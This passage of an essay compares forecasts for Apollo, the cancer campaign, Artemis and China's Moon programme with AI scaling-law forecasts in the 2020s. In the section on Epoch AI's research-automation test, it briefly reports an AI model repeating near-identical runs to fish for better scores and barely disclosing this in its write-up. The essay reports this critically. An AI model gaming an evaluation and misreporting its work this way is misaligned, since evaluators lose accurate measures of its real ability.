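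Panels this small cannot show what experts in general believed. Gordon writes that a Delphi result represents the opinion of its participants and does not predict what another panel would say. A different 19 people might have predicted the IQ machine for 2020. Because so many members came from one institute, the panels may also have shared that institute's assumptions.

### Forecasts that came true on time

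The automation panel did better with tasks that existing computers could do. It expected automated searches of legal information, and direct links between shops and banks to check customers' credit, between 1974 and 1979. The legal database Lexis opened in 1973, and American banks began approving card purchases by computer that year. Both tasks were engineering-limited, because programmers already knew how to store and search records. The same panel was decades early on translation, so poor forecasting skill alone does not explain its errors.

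One research-limited forecast also came true on time. The science panel's final median forecast was that doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes in 2000, with a range from 1990 to 2010. In 1964 nobody knew how to change a gene in a living patient. Doctors first tried gene therapy for an inherited disease in 1990, and a French team reported the first clear success in 2000, giving a slip ratio of about 1. Gene therapy had no program like Apollo, with one sponsor and a public deadline.

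Some of this was probably luck, because the science panel dated 31 developments and a few were likely to arrive near their median dates by chance. But biologists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and were working out the genetic code during the survey. They could at least name the molecule that doctors would have to change, while nobody on the automation panel could have been as specific about intelligence.

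## Later goals that copied Apollo: curing cancer, landing on Mars and returning to the Moon

Campaigners against cancer set a public deadline, with the Moon landing as their model. On 9 December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer bought a full page in *The New York Times* to tell the president, "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The committee asked why the country should not do so by its 200th birthday, in July 1976.

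Mary Lasker, a wealthy campaigner for medical research, organised the advertisement. It quoted her ally Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist who had pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukaemia. "We lack only the will," Farber said, along with the kind of money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. His list roughly matched three of the four explanations for Apollo's success but omitted the fourth, that the science was already known.

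### Conquering cancer by 1976

In July 1970 Congress resolved that the conquest of cancer should be a national crusade, to be completed by 1976. In January 1971 Richard Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". The Senate voted 79 to 1 for an independent cancer agency modelled on NASA. The House wanted to keep the existing National Cancer Institute within the National Institutes of Health. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, kept it there but let the institute's director send a budget request straight to the president.

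The Act contained no date. The campaigners and Congress had hoped for 1976, but no agency had accepted it as a target.

Farber had some reason for hope. In the 1960s doctors began to treat patients with combinations of drugs, and these put many children with leukaemia and most patients with advanced Hodgkin's disease into remission, some of them permanently. But cancers of the blood and lymph respond to drugs unusually well, and most people who die of cancer have solid tumours. The campaigners were extrapolating from the easiest cases, as the promoters of machine translation had done.

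Some scientists objected at the time. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Researchers suspected viruses, chemicals and inherited defects, but nobody knew what change inside a cell made it cancerous.

The institute did try to manage research the way NASA managed rockets. Its Special Virus Cancer Program, begun in 1964, relied on contracts and on a planning chart that Carl Baker, the institute's director when the Act passed, had helped to devise as an alternative to PERT. The chart set out the steps from finding human cancer viruses to making vaccines against them. The steps were logical, but they were useful against cancer in general only if viruses caused most of it, and the planners did not know whether they did. Infections of all kinds turned out to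 cause about 13% of cancers worldwide.

In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt reported that healthy birds carry a gene closely related to the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus. This suggested that cancer can begin when something alters a cell's own genes. Campaigners had chosen that same year for the cure, but researchers were only then making one of the basic discoveries that better treatments would need.

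### What the cancer money achieved

The National Cancer Institute's budget grew from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to $762 million in 1976 and about $7.2 billion in 2025. By a rough calculation, the institute has spent about $300 billion in today's money since the National Cancer Act of 1971, which is close to the cost of Apollo. It has spread the money over more than fifty years and thousands of separate grants.

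In 1971 cancer killed about 199 of every 100,000 Americans, after adjusting for the ageing of the population. The rate was slightly higher in 1976 and peaked at 215 in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen to about 142, 29% below the 1971 level and 34% below the peak.

Much of that fall came from prevention and screening rather than the search for a cure. Researchers led by Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute estimated in 2024 that the United States had averted 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers between 1975 and 2020. They credited about 80% of these to prevention and screening, including more than half of the total to people smoking less. The government had warned the public about smoking in 1964, before the campaign began.

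Treatment also improved a great deal for some cancers. About nine in ten children with the most common form of leukaemia now survive for at least five years, compared with fewer than one in ten in the early 1960s. Drug combinations that include cisplatin, which doctors began using in the 1970s, can cure most men whose testicular cancer has spread. Imatinib, approved in 2001, blocks the faulty protein that drives one type of leukaemia, so developing it depended on knowing what had gone wrong in the cell. Across all cancers, the share of patients alive after five years has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to 70%, though earlier diagnosis accounts for some of the increase.

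If the goal was a general cure for cancer, it is still unmet. The advertisement allowed 6.6 years and 57 years have passed, so the slip ratio is at least 8.7.

Lack of money may partly explain why the cancer campaign fell short. After adjusting for inflation, Apollo's peak budget was about seven times the institute's 1976 budget. With that much money, the institute could have tested more drugs and might have found successes like cisplatin sooner. But its planners would probably have spent a good part of the extra money on the search for human cancer viruses, because they thought the answer lay there. Lack of political will is a weaker explanation, since the institute's budget more than tripled in five years and survived every later change of president.

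### Mars in the 1980s, or by 2019

The plans to send people to Mars had the opposite problem. In September 1969, three months before the cancer advertisement, a Space Task Group under Vice President Spiro Agnew gave Nixon several options for NASA after Apollo. The more ambitious ones included a space station, a lunar base and a landing on Mars in the 1980s. These options required NASA's annual budget to rise from about $4 billion to $8–10 billion by the early 1980s.

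Nixon did not adopt the Mars goal. In March 1970 he said that space spending had to compete with other national priorities. He approved only the space shuttle, in January 1972, and by fiscal 1974 NASA's budget had fallen to about $3 billion. The United States had already won the race that justified Apollo, and in a July 1969 Gallup poll, 53% of Americans opposed an attempt to reach Mars.

President George H. W. Bush tried again on 20 July 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the Moon landing. He proposed a permanent return to the Moon followed by a journey to Mars, and in May 1990 he called for Americans to be on Mars before the landing's fiftieth anniversary in July 2019. NASA took 90 days to produce a plan, and Congress was alarmed by its cost of about $500 billion over some three decades. Bush asked for less than $200 million of new money for fiscal 1991 to begin the work. Congress refused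 nearly all of it, and the programme faded within a few years.

Neither plan got as far as building a spacecraft, so neither tested whether engineers could reach Mars on schedule. Engineers also had more to learn for Mars than for the Moon, including how to keep a crew healthy for two or three years and how to land a heavy craft in very thin air. The plans to return to the Moon are better evidence, since NASA had already landed people there.

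### The Moon by 2020, then by 2024

In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that Americans would return to the Moon by 2020. NASA was to spend $12 billion on exploration over five years, but only $1 billion of that was new. The other $11 billion had to come from the agency's existing programmes, and the later stages depended on money that NASA would save by retiring the shuttle and then the International Space Station.

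The resulting programme, Constellation, fell behind schedule as its expected budgets shrank. In October 2009 a committee under Norman Augustine, a retired aerospace executive, judged that human exploration beyond Earth orbit needed about $3 billion a year more than NASA's budget plan provided. Without that money, the committee concluded, the Moon landing would slip well into the 2030s, if it happened at all. President Barack Obama proposed cancelling Constellation in February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. Congress kept the Orion crew capsule and ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS).

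In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years, which the agency took to mean by the end of 2024. NASA had been planning for 2028. The programme became known as Artemis. NASA asked for an extra $1.6 billion for fiscal 2020, including $1 billion for landers, and Congress gave the landers $600 million. For fiscal 2021 NASA asked for about $3.4 billion for landers and received $850 million.

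NASA got a quarter of the money it wanted, so it chose one lander instead of two. In April 2021 it gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to adapt Starship, its large reusable spacecraft. NASA then lost months to a legal challenge from Blue Origin, a rival bidder. That November the agency's inspector general expected a landing in 2026 "at the very earliest" and total spending of $93 billion on Artemis, according to The Verge Today's *Nasa artemis moon landing 2026 office inspector general report* (2021). The inspector general was less optimistic than NASA, but 2026 was still too early.

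| Goal | Deadline | Years allowed | Minimum slip ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure for cancer (1969 advertisement) | July 1976 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Mars landing (1969 Space Task Group) | End of 1989 | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| Mars landing (1990 speech) | July 2019 | 29.2 | 1.3 |
| Return to the Moon (2004 plan) | End of 2020 | 17.0 | 1.3 |
| Return to the Moon (2019 plan) | End of 2024 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

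The three ratios of 1.3 reflect very different situations. A Moon landing at the end of 2028 would raise the ratio for the 2019 plan to 1.7. Nobody has a funded date for a Mars landing, and the ratio for the 1990 goal is low only because Bush allowed 29 years.

### Where Artemis stands in late 2026

In April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II flew around the Moon, the first people to travel there since 1972. The next flight, Artemis III, was supposed to land on the Moon, but in February NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had changed it to a test in Earth orbit. Orion will practise docking with one or both commercial landers, as Chandra (2026) explains in *Artemis Rewritten*. NASA moved the first landing to Artemis IV, in 2028, and hopes to make a second landing the same year.

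Mueller cut test flights in 1963 to save time and Isaacman has added one, but both replaced a plan that had become unrealistic. The inspector general had already concluded that SpaceX's lander would not be ready for a June 2027 landing, according to NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026).

Artemis III is running about three months late, and a launch in the summer of 2027 is the best case, according to Sauers's *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (2026). In a September email to staff, reproduced in Cowing's *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (2026), Isaacman wrote that NASA was pressing suppliers for overdue valves and actuators (the devices that swivel a rocket's engines). He added that NASA was helping Blue Origin rebuild its launch pad and investigate an anomaly.

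When astronauts can land depends on the landers and the spacesuits, as *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) points out. Collins Aerospace and Axiom Space were competing to supply the suits until 2024, when Collins dropped out because it could not meet the schedule for the space station. That left Axiom as the only supplier. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) from NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the agency, describes NASA as "challenged" to have suits ready for 2028.

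The hardest problem with Starship is refuelling. Starship uses most of its propellant getting into Earth orbit, so other Starships have to refill it there before it can leave for the Moon. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, but nobody has docked two giant spacecraft and pumped hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen between them. SpaceX has moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks within one Starship. By late August 2026, after 13 test flights, it had not attempted a transfer between two Starships, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026).

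Nor does anyone know how many refuelling flights a landing will take. The propellant slowly boils away while it waits in orbit. If the lander needs P tonnes, each tanker delivers q tonnes, the store in orbit loses b tonnes a day, and a tanker arrives every d days, then the number of flights is roughly

n = P / (q − b × d)

Suppose, for illustration, that the lander needs 1,200 tonnes of propellant and each tanker brings 100. With no losses, 12 flights are enough. If two tonnes boil away each day, SpaceX needs 15 flights when tankers arrive every ten days and 24 when they arrive every 25 days. At one tanker every 50 days, the store never fills. A slow launch rate could therefore make it impossible to refuel the lander.

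The actual plan is more complicated because Starship would refuel in two separate orbits, according to Dinner's *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (2026). SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) reports that in October NASA's safety panel urged the agency to review the mission's design because of the refuelling.

Starship's size causes other difficulties. The lander is 171 feet tall, compared with 23 feet for Apollo's, and could tip over on the rough ground near the Moon's south pole. Astronauts would ride an elevator 115 feet down to the surface and would have no other way back in if it failed. NASA and SpaceX also disagree about whether the crew would have enough manual control. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) attributes all three concerns to a March OIG audit and adds that the uncrewed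 test landing does not have to include the elevator. Blue Origin's lander is 53 feet tall, but it also has to refuel in space. NASA will wait for test results before choosing between them, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

Money for the landers is less scarce than it was in 2021. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* reports that NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to them since 2019 and will probably spend more than $18 billion through fiscal 2030. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026) reports that the White House asked for $2.8 billion for fiscal 2027. Fixed-price contracts have limited cost growth to 6% for SpaceX and less than 1% for Blue Origin, but the landers are still behind schedule.

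### China's goal of a landing by 2030

China's space agency announced in May 2023 that it planned to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030. The goal is sometimes given as "by 2030", which would also allow a landing during that year. The agency had about 6.6 years to meet the stricter deadline and 7.6 to meet the looser one. Both are shorter than the 8.6 years Kennedy allowed, but China already had a space station and had landed robots on the Moon.

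China will use lunar orbit rendezvous, as Apollo did, but with two launches. Fan and Li (2026) report in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* that one Long March-10 rocket will carry the Lanyue lander and another will carry the Mengzhou capsule with three astronauts, two of whom will land. Wang Xiang, the lunar programme's chief designer, said this approach suits China's existing technology and facilities, according to Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026). With two launches, China needs neither a rocket as large as the Saturn V nor refuelling in orbit.

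In February 2026 engineers flew a Long March-10 on a low-altitude test and tried out Mengzhou's escape system in flight. They are also building launch facilities on Hainan Island, according to China Daily's *From Earth orbit to deep space* (2026). Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) says that joint rehearsals with Mengzhou and a smaller version of the rocket will come next, followed by a test flight of the full Long March-10, and describes Lanyue's first flight as on schedule.

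Wang wants to test equipment near Earth whenever possible and to fly an uncrewed version of every crewed mission first. According to David (2026), in *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*, an uncrewed Lanyue will rehearse as much of the landing as it can, including the return to lunar orbit and a second docking. This is more cautious than Apollo, whose lunar module first landed with astronauts aboard, but it requires more rockets.

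Apollo landed 20 months after the Saturn V's first flight. If the full Long March-10 flies by the end of 2027, China will have 24 months to meet its goal of landing before 2030. That looks achievable but leaves little time to recover from a serious failure. Most of the news comes from state media, which have little reason to publicise delays. However, Isaacman said in October that China had a "credible" plan to land within three years (Cowing, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). A strong rival helped his case for his own reforms, but his estimate matches the Chinese one.

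### Do Artemis's delays count against known physics?

The delays in returning to the Moon, like the lunar base that was never built, show that known physics is not enough to keep a project on schedule. The clearest case is Mobile Launcher 2, a steel tower that was to support a larger version of the SLS rocket. In 2019 NASA hired Bechtel to build it for $383 million and expected it in March 2023. By early 2026 the contract had grown to $1.6 billion, and auditors thought the tower would not be finished until about December 2026, twice as long as planned (a slip ratio of 2). It would then have needed another year or two of testing.

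Building a launch tower required no new discoveries. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* reports that auditors blamed Bechtel for being reluctant to use NASA's expertise, failing to track risks and struggling to control the tower's weight. NASA has now cancelled or repurposed the tower and several other Artemis systems. NASA OIG reports that together their contracts had grown from $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, with delays of up to seven years.

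The SLS is a similar case with better political support. Congress ordered the rocket in 2010 and wanted it by the end of 2016. It used engines and boosters derived from the shuttle's, and Congress funded it generously every year, partly because the program kept factories open in many states. The rocket first flew in November 2022, 12.1 years after the order instead of the planned 6.2, a slip ratio of about 1.9.

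Funding could be steady without being well directed. Congress paid for the SLS rocket throughout the 2010s, but NASA had no contract for a lander until 2021 or for new suits until 2022, and the lander and suits are now holding up the landing. In the 1960s NASA had to pay for the rocket, capsule and lander at the same time because Kennedy's date applied to all of them. Isaacman criticised programmes built "in the hopes of making everyone happy", which seems a fair description of the SLS.

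The lander's delay also looks smaller when compared with the Apollo lunar module, and much of the apparent slip came from choosing an unrealistic date. Grumman won the lunar module contract in November 1962, and its craft landed on the Moon 6.7 years later. NASA hired SpaceX in April 2021 and wanted astronauts on the Moon by the end of 2024, which allowed 3.7 years for a much larger lander. If Starship took as long as the lunar module, it would land at the end of 2027. Landing in late 2028 would mean it took 7.7 years, only 15% longer than the lunar module.

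Refuelling in orbit is a better challenge to the view that physics matters. Engineers know the laws that govern cold liquids in orbit, but they cannot calculate exactly how hundreds of tonnes of propellant will slosh, boil and flow between two docked spacecraft. Unstable combustion in the F-1 engine was a similar problem. In both cases engineers could specify the next test, which for SpaceX is to dock two Starships and try to transfer propellant. If repeated attempts failed for reasons nobody understood, refuelling would have become research-limited, and the 2028 date would be very unreliable. NASA would still have other routes to the Moon, including the one China is using.

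In 1969 nobody could have written such a list for cancer. With steady funding from 1970, NASA could probably have built a lunar base within a couple of decades. Giving the National Cancer Institute seven times its budget would have bought more research, but no one could have predicted the year of a cure.

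## Scaling laws and the AI forecasts of the 2020s

AI researchers in the 1960s had nothing like the rocket equation, so they could not calculate how much progress a larger budget or a faster computer would bring. Since 2020 they have had a partial substitute in scaling laws, which are measured relationships between an AI model's prediction error and its size, training data and training computation. AI companies also have far more money than Apollo had. If AI has become more like Apollo, forecasts of its progress should have improved.

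### How a scaling law works

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers score these predictions, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability p, and average the results. The average is the model's loss:

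loss = average of −ln p

OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own code, on which a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 (2022) had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 (2023) about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 therefore typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%, and GPT-4 gave it about 40%.

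In its simplest form, a scaling law relates the loss L to the computation C that a laboratory spends on training:

L = E + A / C^α

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as computation increases.

A group at Baidu led by Joel Hestness reported power laws of this type in 2017 for translation, speech and images. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found them for language models, with an exponent of about 0.05 for computation and no sign of a floor in the range they tested. With that exponent and E set to zero, a 10% fall in loss requires

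(1 / 0.9)^(1 / 0.05) ≈ 8.2

times as much computation. Cutting the loss in half would take about a million times as much.

A laboratory can use small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. Suppose three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have losses of 3.00, 2.67 and 2.38. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%, so a run with a million units should reach about 1.5. Engineers can compare two designs this way before paying for the large run. If the large run's loss differs from the prediction, they know something has gone wrong. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

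Tsiolkovsky derived the rocket equation from the laws of motion, but AI researchers found scaling laws by measurement and have already had to correct them. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that laboratories had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation.

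### From loss to abilities

Researchers can predict a model's loss much better than its abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. NASA's planners would have been in a similar position if they had known how much speed each tonne of propellant added but not how much speed they needed to reach the Moon.

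Abilities can appear suddenly even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. That makes the jumps less mysterious, but a forecaster would need to know how many steps a task has and how accurate a model will be on each to predict when a jump will happen.

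Laboratories also improve their models after pretraining, and pretraining loss does not measure this improvement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on this second stage of training. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models improved greatly at mathematics and programming.

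Ivanov estimated how much progress loss alone doesn't capture in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the leading companies' private models.

### How recent forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The table combines some of Todd's results with two results for AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 that two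 of its authors scored separately.

| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
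| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI 2027 | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |

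The survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers had the largest error. In 2024 their median estimate was about 29 years, but the result took less than two, a slip ratio of about 0.06. By the stricter reading, the mathematics of 2026 also fulfilled Simon's theorem prediction, though far later than he expected, with a slip ratio of 6.9.

Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

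A forecaster who picks the wrong trend can be badly wrong within 18 months. The evaluation group METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that AI models can complete reliably. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of these tasks doubled every seven months in METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards. Over 18 months, the first rate gives roughly sixfold growth and the second 35-fold.

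The second set of scores is less one-sided. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. These figures correspond to slip ratios of 1.5 and 1.3, not much worse than Apollo's ratio of 1.24 against its internal target. AI 2027 was meant to be an aggressive scenario, so slower progress is unsurprising. But participants in a separate survey also overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, forecasting 88% by the end of 2025 when the best score was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

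Company leaders, whom many people accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who read their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done well.

Most of these forecasts covered only a year or two, whereas Simon and Minsky made predictions ten to thirty years ahead. The recent forecasts were also mostly about test scores, which companies try to raise. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The recent record is good evidence that people underestimated short-term technical progress, but it cannot show whether the dates now predicted for human-level AI are too late.

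### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist writes that he considers better prediction the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. METR researchers then fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

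Standard scaling laws suggest the opposite. If a laboratory increases its computation by the same percentage every year, its loss should fall by a smaller amount each year. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and again using the exponent of 0.05, a year at the old pace would bring the loss to 0.888 and require about 1.6 times as much computation, while a year at the new pace would bring it to 0.754 and require about 43 times as much. The correct exponent for OpenAI's code may be larger, which would reduce both multiples but still leave a wide gap between them.

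Algorithmic progress can fill the gap by achieving the same performance with less computation, through changes to a model's design, training text or training procedure. A new method that halves the computation needed for a given loss has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's hardware. Researchers led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is equivalent to increasing computation 2.8-fold each year.

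A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks that such gains in efficiency, rather than more computation, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with great uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. If they were right, much of the progress over that year came from something other than larger training runs.

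NASA's engineers could calculate hydrogen's advantage over kerosene before they built the engines. AI researchers usually have to try a new training method to find out how much it helps, and they cannot list methods that nobody has invented yet. This part of AI is still research-limited, because nobody could write the list of tasks in advance.

The sevenfold figure may make the change look more sudden than it was. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, research had progressed steadily, and the loss reflects when OpenAI managed to use it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed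 how its models divide text into tokens.

Broader measures of capability have changed less abruptly. One index rose at a steady rate until 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering, and has risen steadily at about twice that rate since. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), Anthropic's models went through a similar change only in late 2025. In Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and the fourth did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, which could explain why the indexes did not jump in 2026 when the loss did.

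Work that depends on new discoveries can progress fairly steadily when thousands of people are doing it. If a field makes a hundred small discoveries a year, forecasters can expect about a hundred more the next year without predicting any particular one. This kind of forecast fails when a single large discovery changes the rate, as reasoning models did in 2024.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 pace or 2.7 years at the earlier pace. Predicting the pace correctly would still leave those capabilities unknown.

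### A test of whether AI can invent methods

If AI models could make the discoveries themselves, progress might depend mainly on how much computing power companies could buy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to choose an idea, write the code, and run and analyse experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from a human-invented method that teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and Claude Fable 5 achieved almost none.

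Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of the human gain, but the figure falls to 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Both models also repeated almost identical runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up.

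Two newer models already knew the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. The test covered a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. The result is still evidence that companies in 2026 could not get discoveries just by running more copies of a model.

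### OpenAI's dates for automated research

OpenAI has set itself a schedule for automating this work. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he described these goals as the main thrust of OpenAI's research programme.

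On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had allowed about 11 months, and the announcement came after a little over ten, which gives a slip ratio of about 0.9.

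That is close to Apollo's ratio against its public deadline, but anyone with a television could watch the Moon landing, whereas OpenAI chose the definition and measured the result itself. *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that later that month one of OpenAI's research leads told developers that its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. By November its agents were finishing 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These results fit a definition that requires a system to be able to do such tasks, but not one that requires it to do most of them reliably.

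*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

Altman's account of the first date also changed after OpenAI met it. In September 2026 he told developers that the company had predicted a year earlier that it would reach the goal within 12 months. He had originally called the date only plausible and, unlike Webb in 1962, had given no odds. If OpenAI had missed the date, he could have pointed to that wording.

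The 2028 date will be harder to meet. Unlike an intern, who carries out tasks somebody else has defined, a researcher has to find out what is worth trying, which was the weak point in Epoch AI's test. As AI helpers speed up the rest of the work, the tasks that are hardest to automate may also make up a growing share of what people have left to do. OpenAI might even miss the date on purpose. It says it does not know how to let AI fully improve itself safely, and it paused some reinforcement learning in 2026 after a security incident.

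### More money than Apollo

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. In early 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. The whole Apollo programme cost $309 billion in 2025 dollars over 14 years, less than the four companies spent in 2025 alone.

In its most expensive year, Apollo cost about $36 billion in 2025 dollars, excluding buildings and the salaries of NASA staff. The four companies spent about $400 billion in 2025, 11 times as much. Their spending was also larger as a share of the American economy, at about 1.3% of national output in 2025, compared with about 0.36% for Apollo in 1966.

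The comparison overstates what companies spend on research, since many data centres run finished models for customers or have nothing to do with AI. But if only a tenth of the 2025 total went into developing new models, that tenth would still slightly exceed Apollo's peak spending. The four main American AI laboratories of the 1960s had around $3 million a year between them, or roughly $30 million in today's money.

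AI spending is less concentrated than Apollo's. Rival companies repeat one another's experiments and keep their best methods secret, and nobody has Mueller's authority to remove a step from everyone's schedule. The companies also try different approaches at the same time, which is useful when nobody knows which will work. The money comes from customers and investors instead of Congress, so it can continue without a president's support, but investors can withdraw it if they stop expecting a profit.

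Extra funding also does less to guarantee results in AI than it did for Apollo. With an exponent of 0.05, a company that spends ten times as much on computation can expect its loss to fall by about 11%. Much of the progress since 2023 has instead come from better methods, which companies can pay people to look for but cannot schedule.

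## How to forecast a technology that waits on discoveries

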